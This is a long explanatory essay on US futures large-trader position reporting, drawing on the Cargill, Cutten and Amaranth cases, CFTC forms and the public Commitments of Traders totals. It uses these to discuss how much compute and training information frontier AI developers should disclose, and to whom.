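# What futures-market position reporting teaches about disclosure in frontier AI oversight

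## Futures positions, frontier AI and the ways of disclosing them

Futures markets are exchanges on which people trade contracts for the later delivery of goods such as wheat, cattle or Treasury bonds. Since 1923, with two interruptions, United States regulators have collected reports on the holdings of individual large futures traders. They keep the names confidential and publish totals for groups of traders. Governments and researchers are now considering similar reports on the most advanced AI, covering which companies hold the computing power, which are training new models, and what customers do with the finished ones. The futures system's century of successes and failures makes it a useful case for deciding how much an AI company should disclose, and to whom.

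### A wheat contract from sale to buy-back

A futures contract commits one side to sell and the other to buy a fixed quantity of a good in a stated month, at a price they agree on now. On the Chicago Board of Trade, one wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels. The buyer and seller choose the price, the month and the number of contracts. The exchange sets everything else, including the acceptable grades of wheat and the places where a seller may deliver, so any December wheat contract is interchangeable with any other.

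The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has regulated futures markets since the mid-1970s. Its *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives the example of a Kansas farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat. In spring, December wheat futures trade at $3.50 a bushel, which would give the farmer a reasonable profit, so the farmer sells ten contracts. By harvest, a bumper crop has pushed the price down to $3.00. Hauling the wheat to a contract delivery point would cost too much, so the farmer buys ten contracts at $3.00, which cancels the ten sold in spring, and sells the crop near home. The futures trades earn 50 cents a bushel, or $25,000. If the local price is also $3.00, the wheat brings in $150,000, for a total of $175,000, the same as selling it at $3.50. If wheat had risen to $4.00 instead, the farmer would have lost $25,000 on the futures and gained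 the same amount on the crop.

Traders call this hedging. Speculators, who have no crop to protect and trade to profit from price changes, take on the risk that hedgers want to shed. Prices have changed a good deal since the CFTC wrote its example. Wheat for March delivery stood at $5.91 a bushel on 27 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *Soybeans Close Week With Solid Gains* (2026). At that price, the wheat behind one contract was worth about $29,550.

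Traders close nearly all futures contracts as the farmer did, with an opposite trade. The Eighth Circuit put the share at about 99 percent for Chicago contracts in *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971), a federal appeals ruling on wheat futures. The right to deliver, or to demand delivery, still matters. If December futures cost much more than real wheat in December, sellers could buy wheat and deliver it at a profit, which would pull the two prices together.

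A trader's position is the set of contracts the trader holds and has not yet closed. After selling in spring, the farmer is "short" ten contracts, and whoever bought them is "long" ten. Open interest is the total number of contracts outstanding in the market. CME Group, the exchange company, counts only one side of each contract, according to its *Volume and Open Interest Columns Explained*. If the buyer is a flour miller and nobody else has traded, open interest is ten. When the farmer buys the contracts back, the effect on open interest depends on who sells. If the miller sells, open interest drops to zero. If a speculator steps in as a new seller, open interest stays at ten, with the miller long and the speculator short. Total long positions always equal total short positions.

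The farmer never needs to meet the miller. The farmer gives the order to a broker, which American law calls a futures commission merchant, and the broker sends it to the exchange. Each trade then passes through a clearing member, a firm that belongs to the exchange's clearing house and may be the broker itself. The clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so the farmer can buy back from a stranger and owe nothing to the miller. To make sure traders can pay their losses, the exchange or clearing house requires a deposit called margin. In the CFTC's example it is $650 a contract, or $6,500 for the farmer, and the account gains or loses money each day as the price moves. Margin is usually between 2 and 10 percent of a contract's value, so a trader with $1 million could control contracts worth $10 million to $50 million.

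Information about the trader is lost along this chain. The broker knows the farmer's name, but the exchange's daily figures for each clearing member show only its customers' combined positions. In a fictitious CFTC example, one clearing firm's customers hold 2,450 long corn contracts, which could belong to one client or many. A single client could also hold more through a second firm. Regulators therefore get traders' names from brokers and clearing members, together called "reporting firms".

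### Why size matters

Most futures positions affect only their owners. The danger comes when one trader's position is large compared with the goods available for delivery. As each contract nears expiration, CFTC staff check whether the largest long traders' positions exceed the deliverable supply that those traders do not already own.

Suppose the farmer still has ten contracts to buy back as December trading closes, and a single trader holds most of the long contracts, more than the wheat in the approved warehouses could satisfy. The farmer could deliver wheat instead, but the crop is in Kansas and time is short. The other longs have sold out, so that trader is the only large seller left and can charge well above what wheat is worth. Harrington (1981), in *The Manipulation of Commodity Futures Prices*, calls this a squeeze and reserves "corner" for cases where the trader also dominates the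 physical supply. In the most dramatic corner he describes, one trader on the Chicago Board of Trade held a very large long position in July 1931 corn and ended up with 97 percent of the deliverable supply.

The long trader in a squeeze can charge only so much. If the price is too high, short traders will ship in wheat from elsewhere, prices will fall, and the long trader will have unwanted grain to sell. The harder it is to bring in supplies before the contract ends, the more the long trader can charge. Hedgers bear much of the damage, including the farmer in the example, who pays despite having acted prudently.

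The case that American lawyers cite most often on this point involves the grain company Cargill. Harrington recounts that by mid-May 1963 Cargill had built a long position of 1,930,000 bushels in Chicago's May wheat future, just under the legal limit of 2,000,000 for a speculator. It had also sold wheat to Spain, after which only about 50,000 bushels of the cheapest deliverable grade remained in Chicago, enough for ten contracts and mostly in Cargill's own warehouses. At the end of the last trading day, Cargill held 62 percent of the long side and offered to sell at eight cents a bushel above the market. Trading closed with contracts for 420,000 bushels still open, and Cargill later settled its share at roughly fifteen cents above the price of wheat for immediate sale. The appeals judges held that Cargill had manipulated the market by waiting until the final minutes and then demanding an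 abnormal price. They found nothing unlawful in the large position or the Spanish sales taken alone.

Other cases show that the size of a position doesn't settle whether a trader manipulated the market. In 1962 a different appeals court cleared Volkart, a cotton merchant that had held almost 90 percent of the long side of a cotton future, reasoning that the shorts could have had more cotton certified for delivery if they had acted earlier. Harrington thinks that court was wrong, because by the time the squeeze was visible the shorts had no commercially sensible way to get more cotton certified. David Henner held only 12 percent of the open contracts in an egg future in 1968, but he bid the price up in the last seconds of a trading day and lost his case. Large short positions can also do harm. A group that held nearly all the storage onions deliverable in Chicago raised its share of the short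 side of the March 1956 onion future from 25 to 46 percent. According to the CFTC, the price of that future fell from near $2 a bag in late 1955 to 15 cents on its last trading day. Congress banned onion futures in 1958.

So a large position gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but courts find wrongdoing only if there was also a distorted price and an intent to distort it. To ask those questions, the regulator must know who holds the position. A published total for all large buyers wouldn't show this, because it would be the same whether one firm or forty held the positions.

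### Four disclosure regimes

Information about a trader can reach the outside world in four ways, and the difference between them is who learns the name.

| Regime | What the regulator learns | What the public and rival traders learn | Futures example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by name | Each trader's name and position | The same | 35,000 reports on large traders that the Secretary of Agriculture published after a vote of Congress in December 1947 |
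| Published as totals | At least the totals; in futures, also the names behind them | Combined positions by type of trader, with no names | The CFTC's weekly Commitments of Traders report |
| Reported by name to the regulator only | Each large trader's name and position | Nothing about any one trader | The daily reports that brokers and clearing members file |
| Not reported | No names; in futures, only what remains after subtracting reported positions from open interest | The same remainder | Traders whose positions fall below the reporting level |

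A futures position can be disclosed in two ways. When a grain merchant's holding passes the reporting level, the size at which reports become compulsory, the merchant's broker reports it to the CFTC by name. The CFTC then adds it to similar positions in a weekly public table. Congress has barred the agency from disclosing any person's positions except in limited circumstances.

When a position isn't reported to the authorities, the broker still has the client's name and account on file. According to the CFTC, reported positions usually cover 70 to 90 percent of open interest in a market. Its staff don't know how many traders hold the remaining 10 to 30 percent, or how many of those traders are hedgers. They accept that gap because a lower reporting level would mean more work for the firms that file.

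The main dates, from the CFTC's chronology of the years before its creation and the CFTC's chronology of the 1970s, are these:

- 21 September 1922: Grain Futures Act
- 22 June 1923: first large-trader reporting system
- 1927 and 1932–33: temporary suspensions of reporting
- 15 June 1936: Commodity Exchange Act
- 19 December 1947: amendment allowing publication by name
- 13 June 1962: first monthly Commitments of Traders report
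- October 1974: Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act
- 21 April 1975: transfer of regulatory authority to the CFTC

### What an AI overseer may want to know

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models that qualify therefore change over time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

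An overseer will probably want to know first who holds compute, the computing power that AI requires. People measure it in chips, in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in operations performed. The Scientific Advisory Board counts compute among the most promising things to check because large data centres are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that governments can count and restrict, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easier to copy.

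An overseer may also want to know who is training what. In a training run, chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numerical settings to improve its outputs. Engineers often state the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (FLOPS, or FLOP per second, is a speed, and writers often confuse the two.) Some AI laws use such totals to decide which developers must report, but the totals quickly become outdated. The Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training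 compute at the frontier has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, the largest runs become 64 times bigger in three years.

The use of finished models is harder to determine. An overseer might ask whether customers use a model in hospitals, banks or weapons, how many people use it, or whether one customer is using it on an unusual scale for something dangerous. The company that runs the model has much of this information, but it is mixed in with other users' private requests.

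A compute provider is a company that rents or supplies large amounts of AI computing power, usually from its own data centres. A brief from the Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. The brief likens this to the identity checks that banks make on their customers. Compute providers also closely resemble futures brokers, although this comparison is an inference. Like a broker, a provider knows its clients, can watch their accounts grow, and earns the most from the largest ones. Some companies, including Google, both rent out compute and train frontier models, so the provider reporting on a training run may also be the developer.

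The comparison weakens in at least two ways. Every futures contract has a long and a short side and passes through a clearing house, so a regulator can check reported positions against a known total. No institution keeps an equivalent count of all the AI compute in use, and a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another country, a workaround the Scientific Advisory Board raises. The harms also differ, because a squeeze depends on a trader's share of one market and ends when the contract does, whereas a dangerous model may come from a company with a modest share of the world's chips, and its effects have no fixed end.

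Secrecy, though, is a concern in both settings. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about the location or amount of compute could reveal strategically sensitive information. A government that learns how many chips a company has must therefore choose, as a futures regulator does, whether to publish the figure under the company's name, include it in a published national total, or keep it confidential.

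Three questions about the futures system bear on that choice. How does a regulator learn a trader's total position when the trader can split it among several brokers? What have the public totals achieved, and what have the confidential reports achieved that the totals could not? Why have exchanges and brokers, which often see trouble first, so often protected the clients who caused it? Similar questions arise about compute, training runs and the use of models.

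## How a regulator learns each large trader's position

American regulators learn who holds a large futures position mainly from the trader's broker. The CFTC's reporting rules for futures and options are in six parts of its regulations. Part 15 sets the reporting levels, Part 16 covers the data exchanges send, Part 17 covers reports from brokers and clearing members, and Part 18 covers what traders must supply when the CFTC asks. Parts 19 and 21 add further duties for traders and reporting firms.

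### From the broker's books to a name

Suppose a grain merchant has promised wheat to a mill at a fixed price and buys December futures through a broker in case the price rises. On a Tuesday the merchant's position grows from 140 contracts to 160. The merchant is now a large trader, because the reporting level for wheat is 150 contracts in any one expiration month, according to FindLaw's copy of the federal list. At the late-November price, 150 contracts cover about $4.4 million of wheat. The level is 200 contracts for natural gas, 350 for crude oil, 2,000 for ten-year Treasury notes and 25 for any commodity without its own level.

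The broker must report Tuesday's position by Wednesday morning. Because the merchant's position in one contract month has crossed the reporting level, the report must cover everything the merchant holds in wheat futures and options, including, say, 30 contracts for March delivery that would not have been reportable on their own. The broker files again for every business day on which the position is still large enough to report.

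These daily reports list positions by account. To identify who is behind an account, the broker also files Form 102 when the account first reaches the reporting level. The form gives the owner's name, address and occupation, the people who control the trading, and any other accounts linked to it through ownership or control. It also shows whether the account is an omnibus account, in which one broker pools its customers' trades at another broker. The second broker usually doesn't know who those customers are, so the first broker, even if foreign, has to report its own large customers.

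The CFTC can then require the merchant to complete Form 40. The current version, in the eCFR's *Reports by Traders*, the government's online text of Part 18, has 20 numbered items. The merchant must name:

- every parent company, and everyone who owns 10 percent or more of the business
- subsidiaries and part-owned companies that trade derivatives (futures, options and similar contracts)
- outsiders who direct the merchant's trading, and anyone whose trading the merchant directs
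- people who influence the trading without controlling it
- anyone with whom the merchant has an express or implied agreement about trading
- any foreign government with which the merchant is affiliated

The merchant also states its line of business and its purpose in trading each commodity. For Form 40, control means actually directing an account's trading, "by power of attorney or otherwise", so someone other than the named account holder may control it.

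CFTC staff use the two forms to work out whether an account belongs to a new trader or one they already know. If they know the trader, they add the positions together. According to the CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024), this lets the agency measure a trader's overall position across several brokers. This method works for accounts that brokers have reported.

If the data still look incomplete, staff can make a special call, which demands information directly from the trader. The trader has one business day to file a day-by-day record of open contracts, purchases, sales, delivery notices and exercised options. Large traders must also keep records of their private trades, their positions on foreign exchanges and the physical business that their futures hedge, and must hand these over on request. The CFTC says it seldom collects large-trader data by special call, but finds it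 useful when a trader deals through several firms and the ordinary reports may be incomplete.

The system is designed for markets where a broker stands between the trader and the exchange. Where traders deal with an exchange directly, someone else has to file the reports. In September 2026 the CFTC (2026) announced that its staff would let one such exchange, Electron Exchange, file the reports on its direct participants.

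### Checking the brokers

Exchanges send the CFTC daily figures for each clearing member, split into the firm's own positions and its customers' combined positions. These totals don't identify the customers, but they help the CFTC check the brokers' reports.

In the earlier corn example, one firm's customers held 2,450 long contracts in total. If that firm reported a single customer with 2,600, the report would be wrong. Reporting no large customers would also look odd, because 2,450 is nearly ten times the current corn reporting level of 250. In either case, CFTC staff ask the exchange to investigate. CFTC and exchange staff also audit reporting firms on site.

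This check is best at catching a broker that leaves out a very large client or makes a careless mistake, and much worse at catching a client who has arranged to look small at every broker.

### One trader with three brokers

Suppose a speculator wants 420 December wheat contracts and buys 140 through each of three brokers. Each broker sees a client ten contracts below the reporting level, so none files a daily report or a Form 102. The purchases raise clearing members' totals by 140 contracts at a time, which attracts no notice because traders too small to report always hold some share of every market.

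Under Rule 18.01, the common-control rule, all the accounts a trader holds, controls or has a financial interest in, at one broker or at many, count as a single account in deciding whether the trader's position is reportable. The speculator therefore has a reportable position of 420 contracts. But the brokers don't learn about one another through this rule, and under Part 18 a trader files a report only when the CFTC calls for one, so the speculator can keep the required records and wait for a call without breaking any rule in that part.

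How much the CFTC learns depends on how the speculator divides the contracts:

| Contracts at brokers A, B and C | What the brokers report | What a special call could add |
|---|---|---|
| 160, 160 and 100 | 320 contracts, from A and B | The 100 at C |
| 160, 130 and 130 | 160 contracts, from A | The 260 at B and C |
| 140, 140 and 140 | Nothing | All 420, but staff have no name to call |

In the first two cases, one reported account is enough, because it gives staff a name and the common-control rule then obliges the speculator to answer for all three accounts. The rule also applies in the third case, but nobody at the CFTC has a reason to use it.

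The reporting level limits how large a position a trader can hide by splitting it among brokers. At a maximum of 149 contracts per broker, hiding 2,000 would take fourteen brokers. Cargill's position in the squeeze described earlier, 1,930,000 bushels of May 1963 wheat, came to 386 contracts, so hiding it below today's level would take only three. But today's wheat market is far larger, so the same number of contracts would usually have less influence on it.

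The speculator may also direct accounts in the names of a cousin and a friend. The common-control rule covers those accounts, but staff have to discover who gives the orders. If three independent speculators agree to buy together, none of them owns or controls the others' accounts, and the wording of rule 18.01 doesn't clearly cover them. The Form 40 item on agreements does, if they have received the form and answer it honestly.

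Daily reports also miss a trader who buys and sells heavily but holds little at the close. In 2013 the CFTC adopted a rule requiring firms to also identify the owners and controllers of accounts with a large trading volume, whatever position they hold at the end of the day. This gives staff a second way to identify traders, though it does not help them find a speculator who slowly builds three modest positions.

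### Arthur Cutten and the words "is violating"

On 11 April 1934 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, served a complaint accusing Arthur Cutten, a grain speculator and member of the Chicago Board of Trade, of concealing his positions in 1930 and 1931. At the time, a member with 500,000 bushels or more in one grain future, equal to 100 of today's wheat contracts, had to report the position and each day's trades in it. According to Time magazine, the complaint listed 319 days on which Cutten's reports were allegedly incorrect. It also accused him of getting the grain firms that handled his trades "to keep false records and to make false reports". If he did, comparing his reports with the firms' would have revealed nothing, because theirs would have been false too.

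A referee heard the evidence in May 1934. In February 1935 a commission of three Cabinet members found that Cutten had violated the Grain Futures Act and its reporting rules, and ordered every licensed grain exchange to refuse his trades for two years. Cutten challenged the order in court.

His defence depended on the wording of section 6(b) of the Act, not on whether the reports were accurate. The section let the Secretary proceed against a person who "is violating" the law or "is attempting" to manipulate prices. The last alleged violation dated from December 1931, more than two years before the complaint. The federal appeals court set the ban aside, holding that Congress had meant the clause to stop wrongdoing in progress, not to punish past wrongdoing.

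The government answered that a literal reading would make the clause useless, because nobody can detect a reporting violation while it is happening. Cutten's side pointed to a neighbouring section on exchanges, where Congress had written "has failed or is failing to comply", and argued that Congress would have used similar words for traders if it had wanted to reach their past conduct. In *Wallace v. Cutten*, decided on 18 May 1936, Justice Louis Brandeis declined to weigh these arguments because the words of section 6(b) were clear. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cutten without deciding whether he had hidden anything.

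The government lost, but its practical point was good. A false position report looks like a true one on the day it arrives, and investigators usually expose it later by comparing old records. A reporting duty is therefore weak unless penalties apply to past violations. Congress later widened the clause to cover anyone who "is violating or has violated" the Act.

### Amaranth's move to an exempt exchange

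In 2006, Amaranth Advisors, an $8 billion hedge fund, could keep regulators from seeing its whole position without filing false reports, because it held part of the position on an exchange where the law required no large-trader reports.

Two exchanges dominated American natural gas trading. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) sold futures under CFTC supervision. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) sold swaps, private contracts whose final payments followed the closing price of the NYMEX future, so a trader gained or lost about the same on either. In 2000, Congress had exempted electronic energy exchanges like ICE from most CFTC oversight. Critics called the exemption the "Enron loophole", after the energy company that had lobbied for it.

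The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructed Amaranth's positions from NYMEX and ICE trading records. The fund held as many as 100,000 contracts in a single month, equal to about 5 percent of annual U.S. natural gas use. At the time, the CFTC's reporting level was 200 contracts, and NYMEX reviewed any trader with more than 12,000 in one month. The CFTC and NYMEX therefore knew that Amaranth was large, but neither routinely saw its ICE positions.

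On 24 July 2006, for example, NYMEX staff reviewed the fund's holdings. They could see only the first column of figures below, in which a minus sign marks a short position:

| Contract month | On NYMEX | On ICE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | 24,136 | −21,881 | 2,255 |
| January 2007 | 48,692 | 25,605 | 74,297 |
| March 2007 | 32,549 | 2,459 | 35,008 |

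The missing data made Amaranth's September and January positions look much smaller than they were. For October, NYMEX staff saw a large long position when the fund was almost neutral.

On 8 August NYMEX officials told Amaranth to start cutting its September position, which was about 45 percent of open interest in that contract. They were generally comfortable with no more than about a third. Amaranth's traders first shifted contracts into October, and by 10 August the fund held 63 percent of October open interest, which NYMEX's chief regulatory officer called unacceptable. On 11 August, with the September share down to about 29 percent, NYMEX officials said they were satisfied. Meanwhile Amaranth had been adding matching positions on ICE, and its overall size hardly changed. By the time the September contract expired on 29 August, Amaranth's combined short position in September had reached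 104,707 contracts.

The fund's traders knew how the exchanges differed. In April its lead energy trader, Brian Hunter, had written that ICE was attractive because it had no position limits at expiration. Later, when Hunter joked about CFTC inquiries into a price spike, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

NYMEX's limited view also undermined its attempt to keep the September contract's last trading day orderly. At NYMEX's request, Amaranth did not trade in the final half hour. Centaurus, another hedge fund, had been buying heavily against Amaranth, mostly on ICE. After Amaranth stopped selling, Centaurus kept buying, and the September price rose about 60 cents, or nearly 10 percent, in the last hour. The next day Amaranth complained to NYMEX that someone had manipulated the price.

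Between late August and mid-September, Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion and the fund collapsed. Some market observers took this as proof that the market worked, because a reckless trader had failed without harming others. The Senate subcommittee disagreed, arguing that utilities had paid inflated prices for winter gas and passed the cost on to households. It could not determine how much of August's fall in the September price was due to Amaranth, because the price of physical gas was falling too.

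Better information alone would not have solved the problem. The CFTC could already demand data from ICE by special call, but it had no power to limit anyone's position there. In June, NYMEX staff calculated that Amaranth held between 41 and 79 percent of open interest in several gas futures, but they took no action because the shares looked smaller once they included options and swaps on NYMEX.

In 2008 Congress allowed the CFTC to require large-trader reports and position limits for contracts on exempt exchanges that played a significant part in setting prices, and the following year the CFTC applied this power to ICE's main natural gas swap. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then abolished the exemption. In 2011 the CFTC began to require large-trader reports on swaps linked to specified exchange contracts, including NYMEX natural gas, according to the list reproduced by CustomsMobile. A trader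 who made Amaranth's move today would have to assume that the CFTC could see both the futures and the swaps.

### Old files and unfinished rules

Staff still have to combine the two halves of this information. In 2007 the CFTC had about 450 staff, roughly as many as when it began, although trading volume had grown fivefold in ten years. According to the Senate subcommittee, twelve of them assembled position and financial data into one system each day. To add up a trader's holdings across firms and exchanges, analysts compared reports by hand and asked brokers or exchanges for names. The agency wanted a new system to combine trading data across exchanges, estimated to cost $3.5 million to $4.5 million, but its 2008 budget request included no money to start building it.

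Large-trader reports still arrive in a file format that the CFTC adopted in 1986, with each record on an 80-character line in a layout based on the programming language Cobol. In its 2024 rule, the CFTC listed the format's drawbacks. It is prone to errors, and staff can't send automatic corrections back to the firms, so they have to fix mistakes by hand, which could delay the weekly public totals. The data are hard to combine with the agency's other records. Some newer contracts, such as options with more than one strike price (the price at which the holder may buy or sell), don't fit into the 80 characters.

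The replacement is FIXML, a markup language for financial messages that the CFTC already uses for other reports. Exchanges and brokers broadly welcomed it. No commenter opposed letting the CFTC's data director choose the format and publish it in a guidebook, but several worried that staff could impose standards without notice and an opportunity to comment, according to *Delegation Dilemma* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day. Some asked the CFTC to promise consultation, notice or time to adapt before any later change. The agency declined because it thought such conditions could constrain it.

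The CFTC proposed giving firms a year to switch, then settled on two years, which made the new format compulsory from 3 June 2026. But FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends Large Trader Reporting Compliance Date for FCMs and DCMs* reports that more than six months after the agency published the rule, its online portal had not opened for testing. The Futures Industry Association, which represents many of the firms that file, asked for 18 months from when testing could begin. CFTC staff announced the start of testing in January 2026 and now expect firms to comply by 26 July 2027, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues No Action Letter Announces Implementation Updates* (2026). If that date holds, the 1986 format will have been in use for 41 years.

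The rules on ownership and control have taken even longer to settle. The CFTC's 2013 rule moved Forms 102 and 40 online and added a requirement to identify high-volume accounts. Firms had trouble supplying some of the required details, so CFTC staff issued no-action letters, in which they say they will not recommend enforcement over specified failures. The CFTC (2024) extended this relief in September 2024, citing continuing difficulties with compliance. Brokers still file the forms, but the relief covers some of the information about who owns and controls an account, which staff need in order to recognise when one trader is using several brokers.

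In 2018 the FIA and another trade group, the Commodity Markets Council, petitioned the CFTC to rewrite the ownership rule to match the relief. The FIA repeated the request in its *Review of the Commitments of Traders Reporting Program* (2026), a June letter to the agency. By then the relief had been in place for more than ten years.

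## How confidential reports become public totals

Once a week, the CFTC turns one day's confidential reports on large traders into the public tables of the Commitments of Traders report. Section 8 of the Commodity Exchange Act limits what those tables may contain.

### What Section 8 forbids and allows

Section 8 lets the CFTC publish general statistics about futures trading, but nothing that would "separately disclose" a person's market positions, business transactions, trade secrets or customers. The word "separately" allows the weekly tables, because a total for thirty corn traders doesn't separately disclose any one trader's position. But if a total covers only one trader, publishing it, even without a name, reveals that trader's exact position.

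The Act also sets out who can learn what the tables leave out:

- The CFTC must give a congressional committee traders' names and the amounts they have bought and sold, if the committee asks on a matter within its jurisdiction.
- It may pass information to another federal agency, which may disclose it only in certain legal proceedings.
- It may share information with a foreign regulator that will keep it confidential.
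- Under a companion provision, Section 8a, it may tell an exchange the full facts about trading that it believes is disrupting a market, including the traders' names.
- It may reveal a position publicly in its own enforcement cases, in congressional proceedings and in some bankruptcies.
- It may answer a private litigant's subpoena, but first it has to notify whoever supplied the information and wait at least 14 days.

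Congress gave its own committees the strongest of these rights. The CFTC may share confidential data with another agency but must do so when a committee asks, and the Act doesn't bind committees to the secrecy it imposes on agencies. So a trader's confidentiality depends partly on the discretion of elected politicians. The Senate subcommittee that investigated Amaranth named the fund and published its positions, although it had worked them out from exchange records rather than CFTC reports.

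### From Tuesday's close to Friday afternoon

The weekly report covers positions at the close of trading on Tuesday. Brokers and clearing members must file by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The Managed Funds Association (MFA), which represents hedge funds and other investment managers, summarised the CFTC's description of the next steps. Software looks for discrepancies, staff ask firms to explain or correct them, and further checks cover how staff have classified each trader. Foreign firms often send corrections from Thursday onwards, so the review runs into Friday. After final approvals, the CFTC publishes the tables at 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.

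Publication depends on staff being at work, so it stopped during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. The table for 30 September, due on 3 October, came out on 19 November, according to the schedule reproduced by MNI, a market news service. The CFTC first expected to catch up by 23 January 2026, then moved the date up to 29 December 2025 (Mondo Visione, *CFTC To Accelerate Publication Of Backlogged COT Data*, 2025).

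Classification is the step that needs the most judgment. Staff begin with the trader's Form 40 and sometimes talk to the trader as well. The CFTC's *Disaggregated Explanatory Notes* define four categories for physical commodities such as grain, oil and metals:

| Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Producer/merchant/processor/user | Businesses that mainly produce, process, pack or handle the commodity and use futures to manage the risk |
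| Swap dealer | Firms that deal mainly in swaps on the commodity and use futures to offset the risk |
| Managed money | Registered trading advisers and pool operators, plus unregistered funds that the CFTC identifies, including hedge funds |
| Other reportables | Every other large trader |

A company that asks to exceed the position limits because it processes corn would probably go in the first category, and an investment bank that asks because of its corn swaps in the second. If a business does both, staff classify it by its main activity.

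The trader's whole position goes into the chosen category. If the grain merchant in the earlier example also bets on wheat prices, those bets are counted with its hedges. A corporate group can appear in more than one category if its subsidiaries trade separately, because each files its own Form 40. The CFTC asks for a new form about every two years and may then reclassify the trader. It keeps no history of classifications, so when it published three years of back data in 2009, it had to sort old positions by recent classifications, which made the figures less accurate the further back they went.

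The four categories date from September 2009. An older version of the report, which the CFTC still publishes, divides large traders only into "commercial" and "non-commercial". Its commercial group includes swap dealers, even when the customer on the other side of the swap is a hedge fund. In 2008, CFTC staff recommended that the agency separate swap dealers from the other commercial traders. Financial futures, such as those on Treasury bonds, have a separate table with categories suited to banks and funds.

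The CFTC uses one more rule to add up the positions of traders who hold both sides of a market. Suppose a hedge fund is long 160 December wheat contracts and short 30 March contracts. The CFTC counts the 30 that offset each other as "spreading" and the remaining 130 as long. If the grain merchant held the same contracts, the table would show 160 long and 30 short, because the producer category has no spreading column.

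### Corn on 1 December 2026

The figures below are for Chicago corn futures and options at the close on Tuesday 1 December 2026. They come from *CFTC：截止12月1日当周CBOT(芝加哥商品交易所)玉米期货和期权持仓报告* (2026), a copy of the older report on the Chinese financial website 中金在线. Sums and percentages are calculated from its numbers.

| Line | Long | Share of open interest | Short | Share of open interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
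| Non-commercial | 304,307 | 13.6% | 376,493 | 16.9% |
| Non-commercial spreading | 764,437 | 34.3% | 764,437 | 34.3% |
| Commercial | 932,458 | 41.8% | 906,930 | 40.6% |
| All large traders | 2,001,202 | 89.7% | 2,047,860 | 91.8% |
| Everyone else | 230,054 | 10.3% | 183,396 | 8.2% |
| Open interest | 2,231,256 | 100% | 2,231,256 | 100% |

Open interest of 2,231,256 contracts represents about 11.2 billion bushels. The combined table counts an option as a fraction of a futures contract, depending on how closely the option's value follows the futures price.

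On the first line, speculators held 72,186 more short contracts than long ones, so as a group they stood to gain if the price of corn fell. The spreading line is more than twice the size of either figure above it. Traders with spread positions are long one month and short another, or hold offsetting futures and options, and they care more about differences between prices than about the price of corn. The same number appears on both sides because each spread has a long leg and a short one.

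The commercial line includes swap dealers as well as farmers, mills and exporters, so its 932,458 long contracts could belong largely to companies that need corn or to banks passing on other people's bets. The newer report separates the two groups.

The "everyone else" line is the remainder, held by traders below the reporting level. They were net long 46,658 contracts and the commercial group was net long 25,528, which together equal the speculators' net short position of 72,186.

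The CFTC's long format adds the percentage of open interest held by the four largest and the eight largest traders on each side of the market. It gives these shares for total positions and for net positions, which offset each trader's longs against its shorts. These are the only public numbers directly relevant to the danger of a squeeze, but they are consistent with a wide range of sizes for any one trader's position.

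Suppose the four largest longs in a market hold 50 percent and the eight largest hold 54 percent. The fifth to eighth traders then hold an average of 1 percent each. The second, third and fourth must each hold at least that much, so the largest could hold as much as 47 percent. It could also hold as little as 12.5 percent, if the top four are equal. The public figures would be the same in both cases, but only the 47 percent holding would be worrying by NYMEX's rough limit of a third in the Amaranth case. The published percentages also combine all contract months, or all those in a crop year, whereas a squeeze usually takes place in one month.

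### A position without a trader count

Two thresholds protect traders' confidentiality. The CFTC includes a market in the report only if 20 or more traders hold positions at or above the reporting level, a rule that was already in place when it published *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Seeks Comment Regarding Commitments of Traders Reports* (2006). If a category has fewer than four active traders, the CFTC prints a dot instead of the number of traders but still prints the size of their positions.

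The second threshold protects less than it appears to, because twenty traders spread over four categories can easily leave one category with a single member. Suppose the managed-money line for a small market shows 3,100 long contracts and a dot in place of the number of traders. If one fund holds all the contracts, the table reveals its exact position, and the dot hides only whether the fund is alone. If there are two funds, each can subtract its own holding to learn the other's. If there are three, a fund with 1,200 contracts knows that the other two hold 1,900 between them.

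The dot helps most against outsiders who don't know which firms trade the market. It helps less against a broker who already knows some of the positions, or a merchant in a small trade where everyone knows the buyers.

The CFTC uses a slightly different rule in its monthly Bank Participation Report, which gives the combined positions of U.S. banks and of foreign banks in markets where at least five banks hold reportable positions. The report's *Explanatory Notes* cite Section 8 as the reason for the rule. If either group has fewer than four banks, the agency withholds the number of banks in both groups and prints only the total number. If it withheld only the foreign count, a table showing nine banks in all and seven American ones would reveal that two were foreign. The agency still publishes each group's positions, so in a market with four American banks and one foreign one, the foreign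 line is one bank's position.

### Three tests for a safe total

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish, say, the output of an industry with only a few factories. If a total fails one of three common tests, they usually withhold it or merge it into a larger one.

A minimum count requires each published figure to have at least a set number of contributors, often three or four. This deals with the cases above, in which one trader's position is the total or two traders can work out each other's positions.

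A dominance rule treats a total as unsafe to publish if the largest *n* contributors make up more than *k* percent of it, for example if one trader accounts for more than 75 percent.

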